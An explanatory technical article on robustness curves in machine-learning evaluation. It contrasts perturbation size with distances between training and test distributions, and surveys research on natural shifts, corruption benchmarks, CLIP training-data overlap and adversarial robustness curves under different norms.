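# Measuring distance for robustness evaluation: perturbation size and the distance between training and test distributions

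## What a robustness curve shows

A robustness curve plots a machine-learning model's performance against a measure of how far the test data are from a reference set, usually the training data or an unaltered test set. The standard test measures accuracy on data held back from the original collection, which gives a single number that applies only to data much like the training data. But a model often has to work on data that differ more. A chest X-ray classifier, for instance, learns from images labeled with a diagnosis and later receives images of other patients, from other scanners and hospitals.

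An evaluator can get test data that is further from the training data by changing existing samples, for instance by blurring each X-ray. Such a change is called a perturbation, and perturbation size measures how much one sample changed. An evaluator can also find data that already differs because of how, when or where it was collected, such as X-rays from a children's hospital. This difference is called a natural shift, and a distribution distance measures how much the training and test distributions differ.

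In a 2021 MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness*, Brown, Curtis and Goodwin recommended robustness curves to the people who test AI systems for the US Department of Defense. They describe two tests. The first measures robustness to "sample uncertainty", which means small perturbations or corruptions of individual samples. The distance might be the angle by which the evaluator rotated an image, or the Euclidean norm of the change in its pixels. The second measures robustness to "distribution uncertainty", which means data from a different distribution than the designers assumed, perhaps because of a new sensor or a new kind of threat. For this test they suggest the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution differs from another, or a measure that domain experts devise.

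A single drawing illustrates both tests. The vertical axis shows error rate, and the horizontal axis, according to the caption, can show either perturbation size or the distance between original and out-of-distribution data. The two curves are not based on measurements. A year later, in *Tools and Practices for Responsible AI Engineering*, Soklaski, Goodwin and colleagues (2022) plotted measured curves, but only for perturbations. They compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist perturbations, at five perturbation sizes from 0 to 2. The drawing puts perturbation size and distance between datasets on the same axis for convenience, but they are different quantities, and an evaluator who takes the shared axis literally will confuse them.

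### Reading the curve

At distance zero, the curve gives the model's performance on unchanged data. If that performance is poor, the rest of the curve is hard to interpret, because a model that has learned little cannot get much worse. Good performance at distance zero does not guarantee robustness. In the Lincoln Laboratory drawing, the more robust model starts with a slightly higher error rate than the other model but ends with a much lower one, so the curves cross.

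Measured robustness curves also cross. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) found crossings when comparing image classifiers under worst-case perturbations. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, all ten models moved at least two places in the ranking when the perturbation size changed from its usual value. A ranking at one distance is therefore weak evidence about the ranking at another.

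Moving right from zero, a typical curve has a flat stretch, a bend or "knee", a steep part, and a final plateau where the model's output is mostly noise. Levene and Harris (2026) traced this shape on five datasets in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*. They trained a small neural network on each dataset, then added random noise to its numeric inputs without changing the network. The noise level σ ran from 0 to 1 in units of each input's standard deviation. Their vertical axis shows a bound that the error stays under with 95% probability, divided by the error without noise. The curves therefore start near 1 and rise, whereas a plot of accuracy would fall.

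The knee is easy to mistake for the point where the model stops being usable. In the network that predicts US cancer death rates, the knee comes at σ = 0.41, by which point the error bound is already 17.6 times the noise-free error. It had doubled at σ = 0.055. The heart-disease classifier behaves in the opposite way: with noise on every numeric input, its knee comes at σ = 0.16, where the bound has risen by only 18%, and even at σ = 1 it has not quite doubled. (The cancer network is a proof of concept, with 31 data points and no separate test set.)

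An evaluator usually wants to know the tolerated distance, the largest distance at which performance still meets a stated requirement. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness with Expected Viable Performance* (2023) draws the requirement as a horizontal line, which marks off the usable region of the plot. If A(d) is accuracy at distance d and r is the requirement, the cautious definition is the largest d for which A(t) ≥ r at every distance t up to d. Under this definition, if the curve dips below the line and comes back, the tolerated distance ends at the first dip.

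The requirement has to come from the application, because the curve does not supply it. Levene and Harris use twice the noise-free error for their two regression problems and the knee for their three classification problems. They also compute an index that rescales each curve to run between its own lowest and highest values. The cancer network is the most robust of the five by that index, although its error doubles at a lower noise level than any other's when every numeric input is noisy. Rescaling removes the information that a requirement depends on. Brown and colleagues point out that the requirement may be more lenient for data that differ greatly from the training set. The requirement is then a sloping line, and the tolerated distance is where the curve meets it.

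The requirement can also concern either the level of performance or the share of its original performance that the model keeps. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *From Adults to Children*, adapted eight image models to adult chest X-rays and tested them on children's. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random image with a finding above a random image without one, so guessing scores 50%. The scores fell from about 92% on adults to about 78% on children. Inácio and colleagues report the drop and the final level separately. Both figures matter because a model that scored 60% on both groups would show no drop but would be too close to guessing to be useful for either.

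### What can change between training and test data

The training distribution is the probability distribution that produced the training data. In the X-ray case, it assigns a probability to every pair of an image x and a correct diagnosis y, and a sample is one such pair. The joint probability is p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x), where p(x) is how often image x occurs and p(y | x) is how likely diagnosis y is for that image.

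An input shift, also called covariate shift, changes p(x) but not p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. Switching to an X-ray scanner with higher contrast is another example, as long as radiologists judge its images by the same standards.

A conditional shift, or concept shift, changes p(y | x), so that the same image would receive a different diagnosis. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argued in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that this is the main obstacle for X-ray models. When other teams relabelled images from one large public dataset, their labels often disagreed with the original ones. For pneumonia, the F1 score between the two sets of labels was as low as 10%, where 100% is perfect agreement.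 The images differ between datasets too. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a classifier that could tell almost perfectly which of four public datasets an image came from. Neither result shows how much of the performance loss each shift causes. Datasets can be easy to tell apart by features irrelevant to diagnosis. The main evidence of Cohen and colleagues is that some findings transfer well and others badly, which an input shift could also cause if it affects some findings more than others.

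Two hospitals could produce identical images but diagnose them by different standards. Any distance computed from the images alone would then be zero on the horizontal axis, but measured performance would still fall.

The support of a distribution is the set of inputs that it can produce. More exactly, an input belongs to the support if every neighbourhood of it has positive probability. If the training data contain only adults, an infant's X-ray probably lies outside the training support. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that conditional shift is then meaningless. Measuring it would require comparing the diagnoses that the training and test distributions assign to the infant's image, but the training distribution assigns none, so any value is consistent with the data. They instead compare diagnoses at nearby points of the two distributions,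 so the distributions need not share any inputs.

Subpopulation shift is a change in how often existing kinds of input occur. In the notation of *Change is Hard* (2023), the training distribution is a mixture Σ α_g P_g over groups g, and the test distribution is Σ β_g P_g, with the same groups in new proportions. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of outpatients' images and 20% of intensive-care images, and its training data was 70% outpatient and 30% intensive care. Its overall error on that mixture is 9.5%. At a hospital where intensive care supplies 50% of the images, the error is 12.5%, and at one where it supplies 10%, the error is 6.5%, although both hospitals differ from the training data by 20 percentage points. In the general result of *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), the change in error likewise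 depends on how far the proportions move, how much the groups' error rates differ, and whether the move is towards the harder groups, but a distance measures only how far the proportions move.

*Encoding Hierarchical Information in Neural Networks helps in Subpopulation Shift* (2021) applies the term "subpopulation shift" to test groups that never occur in training. But under the mixture definition, giving children's X-rays to a model that has seen only adults' is not a subpopulation shift, because the children's X-rays are outside the support of the training distribution.

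### Samples with and without an original

An evaluator who blurs an X-ray still has the original, so they can measure how much the image changed, see whether the prediction changed, and usually assume that the correct diagnosis did not. Scionis and colleagues build their whole curve from such pairs of original and altered images. Each image has a smallest change that makes the model err, and the curve's value at size ε is the share of images for which this change is larger than ε. The curve never rises as ε grows, because a larger ε also allows every smaller change.

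A child's X-ray in a paediatric dataset has no adult original to measure from, so only the two datasets as a whole can be compared. One way to tell the two kinds of distance apart is to shuffle the order of the test images. The average perturbation size becomes meaningless because each image is then compared with the wrong original, while a distribution distance stays the same.

In *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models*, Stammel, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) worked with both kinds of data. They could match real images from a second scanner only as a group, by choosing a subset with the same mix of ages and pneumonia cases as the first scanner's images. They also used a generative model to redraw each patient's image as if the other scanner had taken it, which gives each real image an artificial counterpart. Brown and colleagues describe another intermediate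 case, in which a speaker repeats the same phrase with more and more noise in the room, so each recording has a counterpart but differs from it in more than the noise.

A curve over natural shifts does not have to fall. When Stammel and colleagues trained on scans from one manufacturer's scanner and tested on scans from the other's, performance dropped in one direction and rose in the other. Rafferty and Rajan's results also show that a set of natural test results looks little like a curve until someone supplies a distance. The table gives AUROC, on a scale from 0 to 1, for DenseNet161, one of their seven network designs. PadChest comes from a hospital in Spain, and the other three datasets come from the United States.

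| Other dataset | Trained on PadChest, tested on the other | Trained on the other, tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| None (PadChest only) | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.814 | 0.723 |
| CheXpert | 0.646 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.578 | 0.490 |

The middle column gives four scores but no distances to plot them against on the horizontal axis. Sorting the datasets by score would produce a falling curve, but the reasoning would be circular because the scores would determine the distances.

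The two tests also use separate software. The Pentagon slides in *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (ai.mil, 2024) list one library for evaluating dataset similarity and drift, and a different toolkit, NRTK, for generating realistic image perturbations.

### Choices behind the axis

Before plotting a robustness curve, an evaluator has to decide where the test data come from. If the data are perturbed, the evaluator must also choose between random perturbations and those that harm the particular model most. Random perturbations estimate average behaviour, and worst-case ones estimate a lower bound. Brown and colleagues advise reporting both.

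The reference set is easy to leave vague. The caption of the Lincoln Laboratory drawing mentions perturbations of training samples, but the accompanying text describes perturbing test samples and puts the original test set at distance zero. Zero means that nothing changed if the reference is the clean test set, but if the reference is the training data, even an ordinary held-out test set will usually lie at some distance, because two random draws from the same source are rarely identical. The evaluator then needs to know that distance before interpreting a larger one.

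The representation is the list of numbers used to compare inputs, such as raw pixels or the internal features of a neural network. Public X-ray datasets carry traces of their origin, such as text markers and the effects of image processing. Images from two hospitals will tend to be far apart in a representation that keeps those traces, but may be close together in one that discards them. The choice of distance, whether a norm, an angle or a divergence, is separate from the choice of representation.

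Finally, the model may or may not stay the same along the axis. Levene and Harris keep it fixed, so every point on a curve describes one network. In the right-hand column of the table, each row is a different model, and CheXpert and ChestX-ray14 change places. Both columns are legitimate experiments, but the first tests how a given model performs on new data, and the second tests which training data suit a given hospital. Smaller adjustments to the model also matter. Cohen and colleagues recalibrated each model on the dataset under test, whereas Rafferty and Rajan kept the decision thresholds they had set on the home dataset, as a hospital that buys a finished product would probably have to do.

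## Choosing between perturbed samples and naturally shifted data

An evaluator can turn one labelled test set into dozens by perturbing the samples. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested image classifiers on 79 shifted test sets for each source dataset. Of these, 75 were made by applying 15 corruptions, such as blur, fog and sensor noise, to the original images at five severities each, and only four were collected separately.

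Perturbing also lets the evaluator choose how strong each perturbation is, so the points on the horizontal axis can be as close together as needed. A perturbed image keeps its original label as long as the object is still recognisable. Because nothing else in the image has changed, a fall in accuracy under blur must be due to the blur.

Naturally shifted data contain the changes that occur in deployment, including ones nobody thought to simulate, but those changes occur together. In Camelyon17, a set of breast-tissue images for detecting tumours, the test images come from a hospital that is not in the training data. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, so if accuracy falls at the new hospital, the evaluator cannot tell from that alone whether the stain or the scanner caused it. In iWildCam, a set of wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, the angle, lighting and background all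 differ between cameras.

Natural data also needs labels, and label errors can look like a lack of robustness. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) therefore used only natural test sets whose labels people had reviewed thoroughly, so that an ideal classifier would lose little accuracy on them. Two of these sets are made of video frames and have only 1,109 and 2,530 images. An accuracy of 70% on 1,109 images has a 95% margin of error of about 2.7 percentage points, larger than many differences researchers want to detect. The classes of the larger video set also match ImageNet's poorly, which probably added more noise.

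How the images were chosen also matters. ImageNet-A consists only of unmodified photographs that one network, a ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each additional percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Although the photographs are natural, their difficulty depends on one model's mistakes, much as a worst-case perturbation does.

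### Perturbing the measurement or the scene

A perturbation can change the recorded data or the scene in front of the sensor. Brown and colleagues contrast adding Gaussian noise to a recording with having the speaker repeat the phrase in a noisier room. Changing the recording is usually easier and cheaper, but it may be hard to say what a given amount of added noise corresponds to in a real room. They recommend also testing changes to the scene whenever possible, but warn that the evaluator may have to design a special measure of the size of those changes.

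Perturbed samples and naturally shifted data can affect a model differently. Halving the pixel values of a photograph only darkens it. Dimming the lamp that lights the scene also makes many cameras raise their sensitivity or lengthen the exposure, which adds noise or motion blur.

Rendered images are a compromise between perturbed samples and naturally shifted data. In one experiment, *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) tested how well models estimate the pose of objects in images rendered with varied lighting and textures. The evaluator controls a rendered scene exactly and knows the correct answer, but can vary only what the renderer simulates.

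Video provides unmodified images that each have a near-original for comparison. Taori and colleagues compared a model's accuracy on selected frames with its accuracy on the worst frame among each one's close neighbours, which look almost the same to a person.

### Separating robustness from accuracy

Perturbed samples are easier to produce than naturally shifted data, but they can replace it only if models that are robust to perturbations are also robust to natural shifts. Testing this requires a measure of robustness that is not just a measure of overall accuracy. Suppose model A scores 80% on the standard test set and 75% on a shifted one, while model B scores 90% and 76%. Model B is slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but its accuracy dropped by 14 points, compared with 5 for model A.

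Taori and colleagues, who give this example, compare each model with what its standard accuracy would lead one to expect. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β(x) gives the shifted accuracy of an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. To estimate it, they plot 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method, convert both accuracies to the logit scale, log(p / (1 − p)), and fit a straight line. If that line gave β(0.80) = 0.68 and β(0.90) = 0.79, model A would have an effective robustness of +7 points and model B of −3.

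A positive value does not mean that a robustness method is useful, because the method may have lowered both accuracies, but the standard one more. They therefore also report relative robustness, τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f), where f′ is model f after the robustness method is applied. A useful method should be positive on both measures.

Neither number involves a distance. Effective robustness compares many models on one shift, whereas a robustness curve shows how a single model performs as the degree of shift changes. The evaluator has to fit a new β for every shifted test set, and an effective robustness of 3 points on one set does not measure how far that set is from the training data. Effective robustness is useful when there is only one natural test set and no sensible way to place it on a scale of shift. But it requires many comparable models, which an evaluator with a single product to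 test may not have.

Correcting for accuracy on ordinary images can change the conclusion. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on images with gradually increasing changes and found that larger versions of the vision model DeiT3 lost less accuracy than smaller ones. But the larger versions were also more accurate on ordinary images. With that accuracy held constant, the correlation between model size and accuracy on the changed images was −0.36, so size itself gave no extra robustness.

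### Whether robustness to perturbations carries over

In 2020 most research on robustness used synthetic changes to images. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions to find out whether improved robustness to such changes also helped with natural shifts. The models included 86 with an explicit robustness method, such as adversarial training (training on worst-case perturbations) or special data augmentation. Another 30 were trained on much more data than the standard training set contains.

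Robustness to synthetic changes transferred little or not at all to ImageNetV2, a new test set that closely repeats the way ImageNet was collected. For the ordinary models, standard accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2 almost perfectly. Many of the other models had high effective robustness to synthetic changes but hardly any on ImageNetV2. Across these models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

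This is partly because the models had so little effective robustness on ImageNetV2 to predict. Even among the accurate models, the highest was only 2.1 points. But comparisons with the other natural shifts led to similar conclusions. The only method that helped on several natural shifts was training on larger and more diverse data, and it did not always work. One model trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of 1.1 points on ImageNetV2, and another trained on the same collection had −0.23.

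Miller and colleagues then examined the straight line by training thousands of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotting each one's accuracy on the training distribution against its accuracy on a shifted one. On many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a line when both axes used the probit scale, which is similar to the logit. For models trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) was at least 0.995 on three separately collected test sets and 0.990 on the original test images with artificial fog. Changing the architecture, training length or number of training images moved a model along the line but not off it.

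These lines help explain why corruption tests can look more informative than they are. If standard accuracy predicts both accuracy in fog and accuracy on a new dataset, the two shifted accuracies will correlate across models, even if resistance to fog doesn't improve accuracy on the new dataset.

The lines also have exceptions. On Camelyon17, models with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new one. On CIFAR-10 with independent Gaussian noise added to the pixels, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when the researchers gave the noise the same covariance as the images, so that its pixels varied together as the images' pixels do.

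*Accuracy on the Line* includes a simple mathematical model of why this might happen. Each of two classes is a round Gaussian cloud of points in d dimensions, and a classifier separates them with a flat boundary. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, and also displaces their centres in a random direction. If the classifier does not depend on that direction, then with high probability

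Φ⁻¹(acc₂) ≈ (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(acc₁),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The error in the approximation shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% standard accuracy would score about 88% on the shifted data, and one with 80% would score about 72%.

The proof assumes that the direction of the shift is independent of the classifier. An adversary who chooses the direction after seeing the classifier violates this condition, so the line can disappear. This is one reason to expect worst-case perturbations to rank models differently from natural shifts, which arise independently of any particular model. The condition can also fail when a model was trained on data that resemble the shifted set.

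*Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022) found that a rising line between standard and shifted accuracy was only one of several patterns. The team started with nine network designs pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks on new tasks, and tested them on 172 pairs of training and naturally shifted test datasets. Some pairs, such as clip art to sketches, produced a rising line. Others produced a vertical line, where models with nearly the same standard accuracy had very different shifted accuracies, or a horizontal one, where every model failed on the new data. A fourth group, including one pair of wildlife camera locations, showed no clear trend.

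For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues also asked which measurements on the familiar data best predict accuracy on the new data. Standard accuracy was the best of these on average. Accuracy on corrupted images also correlated strongly with accuracy on the new data, but most of that correlation disappeared once they subtracted what standard accuracy already predicted. Accuracy under adversarial attack added almost nothing. When available, accuracy on other naturally shifted datasets for the same task was a better predictor than any of these. They conclude that corrupted images should not replace real shifted data.

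They never saw a negative correlation, in which models with higher standard accuracy do systematically worse on the shifted data. But Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed that wrong labels in the training data, combined with input features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to produce one. If the training labels are noisy, an evaluator should therefore be wary of choosing a model by standard accuracy alone.

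### Perturbations that do predict natural shifts

The averages hide some cases where a particular perturbation is informative about a particular natural shift. The clearest is the video test by Taori and colleagues, in which adversarially trained models, which learn to ignore small pixel changes, had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of neighbouring frames and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ only slightly. The models were still no better in practice. On the first set, the adversarially trained versions of one common network scored 8.5 points lower on the worst frames than the ordinary version, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

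Results were better on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's objects. One adversarially trained model had an effective robustness of 22.7 points. Its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so adversarial training also improved accuracy on the renditions. Combining DeepAugment and AugMix, two methods that alter the training images in varied ways, gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. ImageNet-R changes texture and style far more than ImageNetV2 does, and both kinds of training may make a model rely less on fine texture, though these scores do not establish that.

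Robustness to brightness changes and Gaussian blur correlated better with robustness to new datasets than robustness to most other corruptions did. But models trained on brightened or blurred images had no substantial effective robustness on those datasets. A corruption can therefore be useful for comparing existing models but a poor target for training, because training on it may raise the score without any benefit in deployment.

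Wenzel and colleagues found two more exceptions. Corruption tests predicted natural robustness better for models trained on artificial images, such as sketches or simulations, and tested on real ones than for models trained on real images and tested on artificial ones. Corrupted data also helped predict calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Models with good calibration on familiar data often had poor calibration on new data, and their calibration on corrupted images was a better predictor of it.

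These cases justify choosing perturbations that resemble the expected change, such as small shifts between frames for a video system, but not treating an average score over a long list of standard corruptions as a measure of general robustness. Even with a well-chosen perturbation, an evaluator needs at least one natural test set to confirm that robustness to the perturbation goes with robustness to natural shift on the task.

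### Training data from the whole web

The natural test sets built around ImageNet are all designed for models trained on ImageNet or similar data. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with captions, using 400 million pairs. Public versions have been trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of similar size taken from the web. These models did far better than ImageNet models on sketches and renditions, and seemed to have unusually high effective robustness.

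Shi, Carlini and Balashankar (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, pointed out that the comparison is flawed because the baseline β used ImageNet accuracy as the standard, and ImageNet is not the training distribution of a model trained on LAION. When they controlled for accuracy on several test sets that together covered the training data of all the models, the advantage of the CLIP-like models shrank.

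A more direct test is to remove test-like images from the training data and train again. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues did this in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) for several test sets, including ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of ImageNet's objects. About 3.1% of these drawings had near-duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's training set. For each drawing, the team found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the drawing than that image was. This removed 8.3 million of about 201 million training images.

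After retraining, CLIP's accuracy on the drawings fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same standard accuracy would score roughly 14%, so close matches to the test images explained only about 5 points of CLIP's original 36-point lead.

But the deletion had left many other renditions, such as sketches and paintings, in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, estimated that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of the images in one of the pruned training sets. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions, and built a training set of 57 million images, almost all natural photographs. They also removed images of the wrong kind from the test sets. The table gives the accuracy of CLIP models that they trained from scratch on datasets of equal size.

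| Training data | Accuracy on natural photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

The middle row is the most informative because it isolates the effect of renditions. Replacing some photographs with renditions, and changing nothing else, more than doubled the accuracy on renditions. The difference between the first and last rows could have come partly from ambiguous images, such as collages, because a random sample of LAION also contains many of those. The disadvantage of training without renditions was about the same at every dataset size from 4 million to 57 million images.

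The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needed drawings in its training data, but not near-copies of the test drawings. Whether ImageNet-Sketch is outside the training distribution of a LAION model therefore depends on what the evaluator wants to test. It is still a fair test of whether the model can recognise a new drawing, but neither it nor ImageNet-R can still be used to test whether such a model can cope with a style absent from its training data.

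Some older test sets have this problem to a lesser degree. By the 2023 study's similarity measure, ImageNetV2, ObjectNet (photographs of objects in unusual positions) and ImageNet-A were about as similar to LAION as to ImageNet's training set. On these three sets, the models trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as those trained on ordinary LAION data, so renditions in the training data do not explain CLIP's advantage there.

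ImageNet-C, which applies blur, noise, weather effects and compression to ImageNet's test images, was long the usual corruption benchmark. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) easily found similar blurred, noisy and compressed images in LAION. A model trained on LAION may therefore score well on ImageNet-C because it saw those corruptions in training, whereas a model trained on ImageNet would have had to handle unfamiliar ones.

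They replaced the corruptions with six artificial distortions that they expected to be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small pictures, another breaks it into bent vertical lines, and a third covers it with stickers cut from other images. Models kept high accuracy on ImageNet-C as severity increased, but their accuracy fell much more steeply on the new distortions. Results also varied more between models. Across nine models trained on LAION data, the standard deviation was about 27 points on the new distortions, compared with about 10 on other common benchmarks.

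Such strong distortions may make the object unrecognisable, in which case the original label no longer applies. Li and colleagues fine-tuned one model on distorted images to find out how much information the distortions had left. Its accuracy rose from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines and from 24.6% to 67.4% on stickers. Most of the images therefore still contained enough information to identify the object, although the model may have used cues that people would not. In a separate laboratory test with 19 people, the best models of the time matched or beat the best human on most of the distortions, but people did better on the strongest vertical lines.

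The evidence that these images lie outside LAION is less firm. The strongest reason to think the distortions are new is how odd they are. Models also do worse on these images than on ImageNet-C, but a robustness test is supposed to measure difficulty, so difficulty cannot also establish the distance. The Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION was about 70 for the new images and about 40 for ImageNet-C. But it compares the averages and covariances of image features, so a set of only blurred photographs could also be far from LAION by this measure, even if LAION contained millions of them.

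That oddness is also a drawback, because few deployed systems will ever have to process a photograph made of bent vertical lines. Realistic corruptions probably already appear in the training data of models trained on most of the web, so corruptions that are certain to be new to these models tend to be unrealistic. Even the unrealistic ones may not stay new. The dataset is public, and later collections of web data may include it, although Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it.

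Evaluators often cannot inspect a model's training data. They can still measure perturbation size, with the clean test set as zero. The resulting curve shows how performance changes as, for example, blur increases, but not how the model performs on unfamiliar data. For natural shifts, the safest source is data the developer could not have used, such as unpublished X-rays that a hospital took after the model was finished. Even these may resemble the training data. That does not matter if the aim is to predict performance at that hospital, but the result should not be reported as evidence that the model can handle unfamiliar data.

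## Measuring perturbation size with a norm

When every test sample has an original, the evaluator can subtract the original from the test sample. A norm turns this difference, a list of numbers, into a single size. Suppose a sample consists of four measurements between 0 and 1, and a perturbation turns (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) into (0.2, 0.8, 0.5, 0.4). The difference is δ = (0, 0.3, −0.4, 0), and each of the four usual norms gives it a different size.

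| Norm | Definition | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ₀ | Number of entries that changed | 2 |
| ℓ₁ | Sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| ℓ₂ | Square root of the sum of squared changes (Euclidean length) | 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | Largest absolute change | 0.4 |

Strictly speaking, ℓ₀ is not a norm. Doubling a change should double its size, but the number of changed entries stays the same.

The four sizes differ much more for images. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 numbers in total. Changing one number from 0 to 1 has size 1 under every norm. Changing all of them by 8/255, a common test size, has size 0.031 under ℓ∞, 1.74 under ℓ₂ and 96 under ℓ₁. The second change is therefore 32 times smaller than the first under ℓ∞ but 96 times larger under ℓ₁. ℓ₀ suits tests for a few dead pixels because it counts the changed values, while ℓ∞ suits tests for a small error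 in every pixel.

All four norms compare images pixel by pixel, so shifting an image sideways by one pixel can count as a large change. Wasserstein distances, which measure how far brightness has to move, avoid this problem.

Columns in tabular data need a common scale before a norm can combine them. Otherwise, a one-year change in age will count the same as a one-unit change in blood pressure. Levene and Harris used standard deviations as the common scale, and they left categories such as gender unchanged because the altered record would describe a different person.

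### From smallest perturbations to a curve

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting a classifier's error under worst-case perturbations against their size, in place of a score at one size. The same curve in terms of accuracy is

A(ε) = the fraction of samples that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

We can't test every perturbation at every ε, but we can draw the whole curve of accuracy against ε from the size m of each sample's smallest harmful perturbation. If the model is already wrong on the unperturbed sample, m = 0. For example, if five samples have m = 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.8, accuracy starts at 80% and drops to 60% at ε = 0.1, 20% at ε = 0.3 and zero at ε = 0.8.

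For a linear classifier, which computes w·x + b and chooses a class by its sign, m has a simple formula. For a correctly classified sample, m is |w·x + b| divided by the ℓ₂ norm of w when perturbation size is measured in ℓ₂, by the ℓ₁ norm of w when it is measured in ℓ∞, and by the largest absolute weight when it is measured in ℓ₁. Neural networks have no such formula, so evaluators have to estimate m.

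One way to estimate m is to search for small perturbations that cause an error. If the search finds one, m is at most its size, so the estimated curve lies on or above the true one, and more searching can only lower the estimate. Scionis and colleagues combined several search methods and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. They estimated curves for 30 models under all four norms, using 1,000 images per model and budgets of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries (forward or backward passes through the network) per image.

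One suggested way to save computation is to reject a new model if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established model's curve after 12,000, because further searching could only lower the new model's curve. This works if everyone accepts 12,000 queries as the standard, but it does not prove that the true curves are in the same order, since a longer search could also lower the established model's curve. The search methods all rely on the network's gradients, so a model with parts that hide its gradients may appear more robust than it is.

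Formal verification bounds m from below by proving that no perturbation up to a given size changes the classification. Bosman, Münz and colleagues did this in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* for three networks that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For each image, they looked for two perturbation sizes, 0.002 apart, where the network was provably safe at the smaller and failed at the larger. Each attempted proof could take up to an hour, and about 2% of cases ran out of time or memory. Verification gives a lower bound on the true curve, but the computation it needs limits it to fairly small networks.

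### Why one perturbation size can mislead

In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 reported accuracy at a single ε. To show why this is a problem, they tested five CIFAR-10 classifiers with the same architecture but different training methods. The table gives their accuracy under worst-case ℓ∞ perturbations. Here "wide margins" means that training pushed the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, away from the samples.

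| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss function | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Wide margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Wide margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four robust methods at 8/255. All three sizes are within the usual range for this dataset, so researchers could report either result by choosing ε.

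Crossings also occur under formal verification, so imperfect searches do not fully explain them. Two of the networks that Bosman and colleagues verified have similar accuracy at ε = 0.012, 94.8% and 93.9%. At ε = 0.04, the first network's accuracy is 40.4% and the second's is 71.9%. In a larger comparison, Scionis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 models under ℓ₂, and 17 of them moved at least five places as ε changed.

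Testing at a few more sizes helps, but the models' curves could still cross between the tested sizes. Risse and colleagues proved that for any two finite lists of sizes with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is better at every size on the first list and the other is better at every size on the second. A full curve can also show that a model was tuned to the test. Risse and colleagues' curves for MNIST and for Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, change slope at about ε = 0.1, the size the models were trained to resist. This could mean that training moved the decision boundary just past that size and little further.

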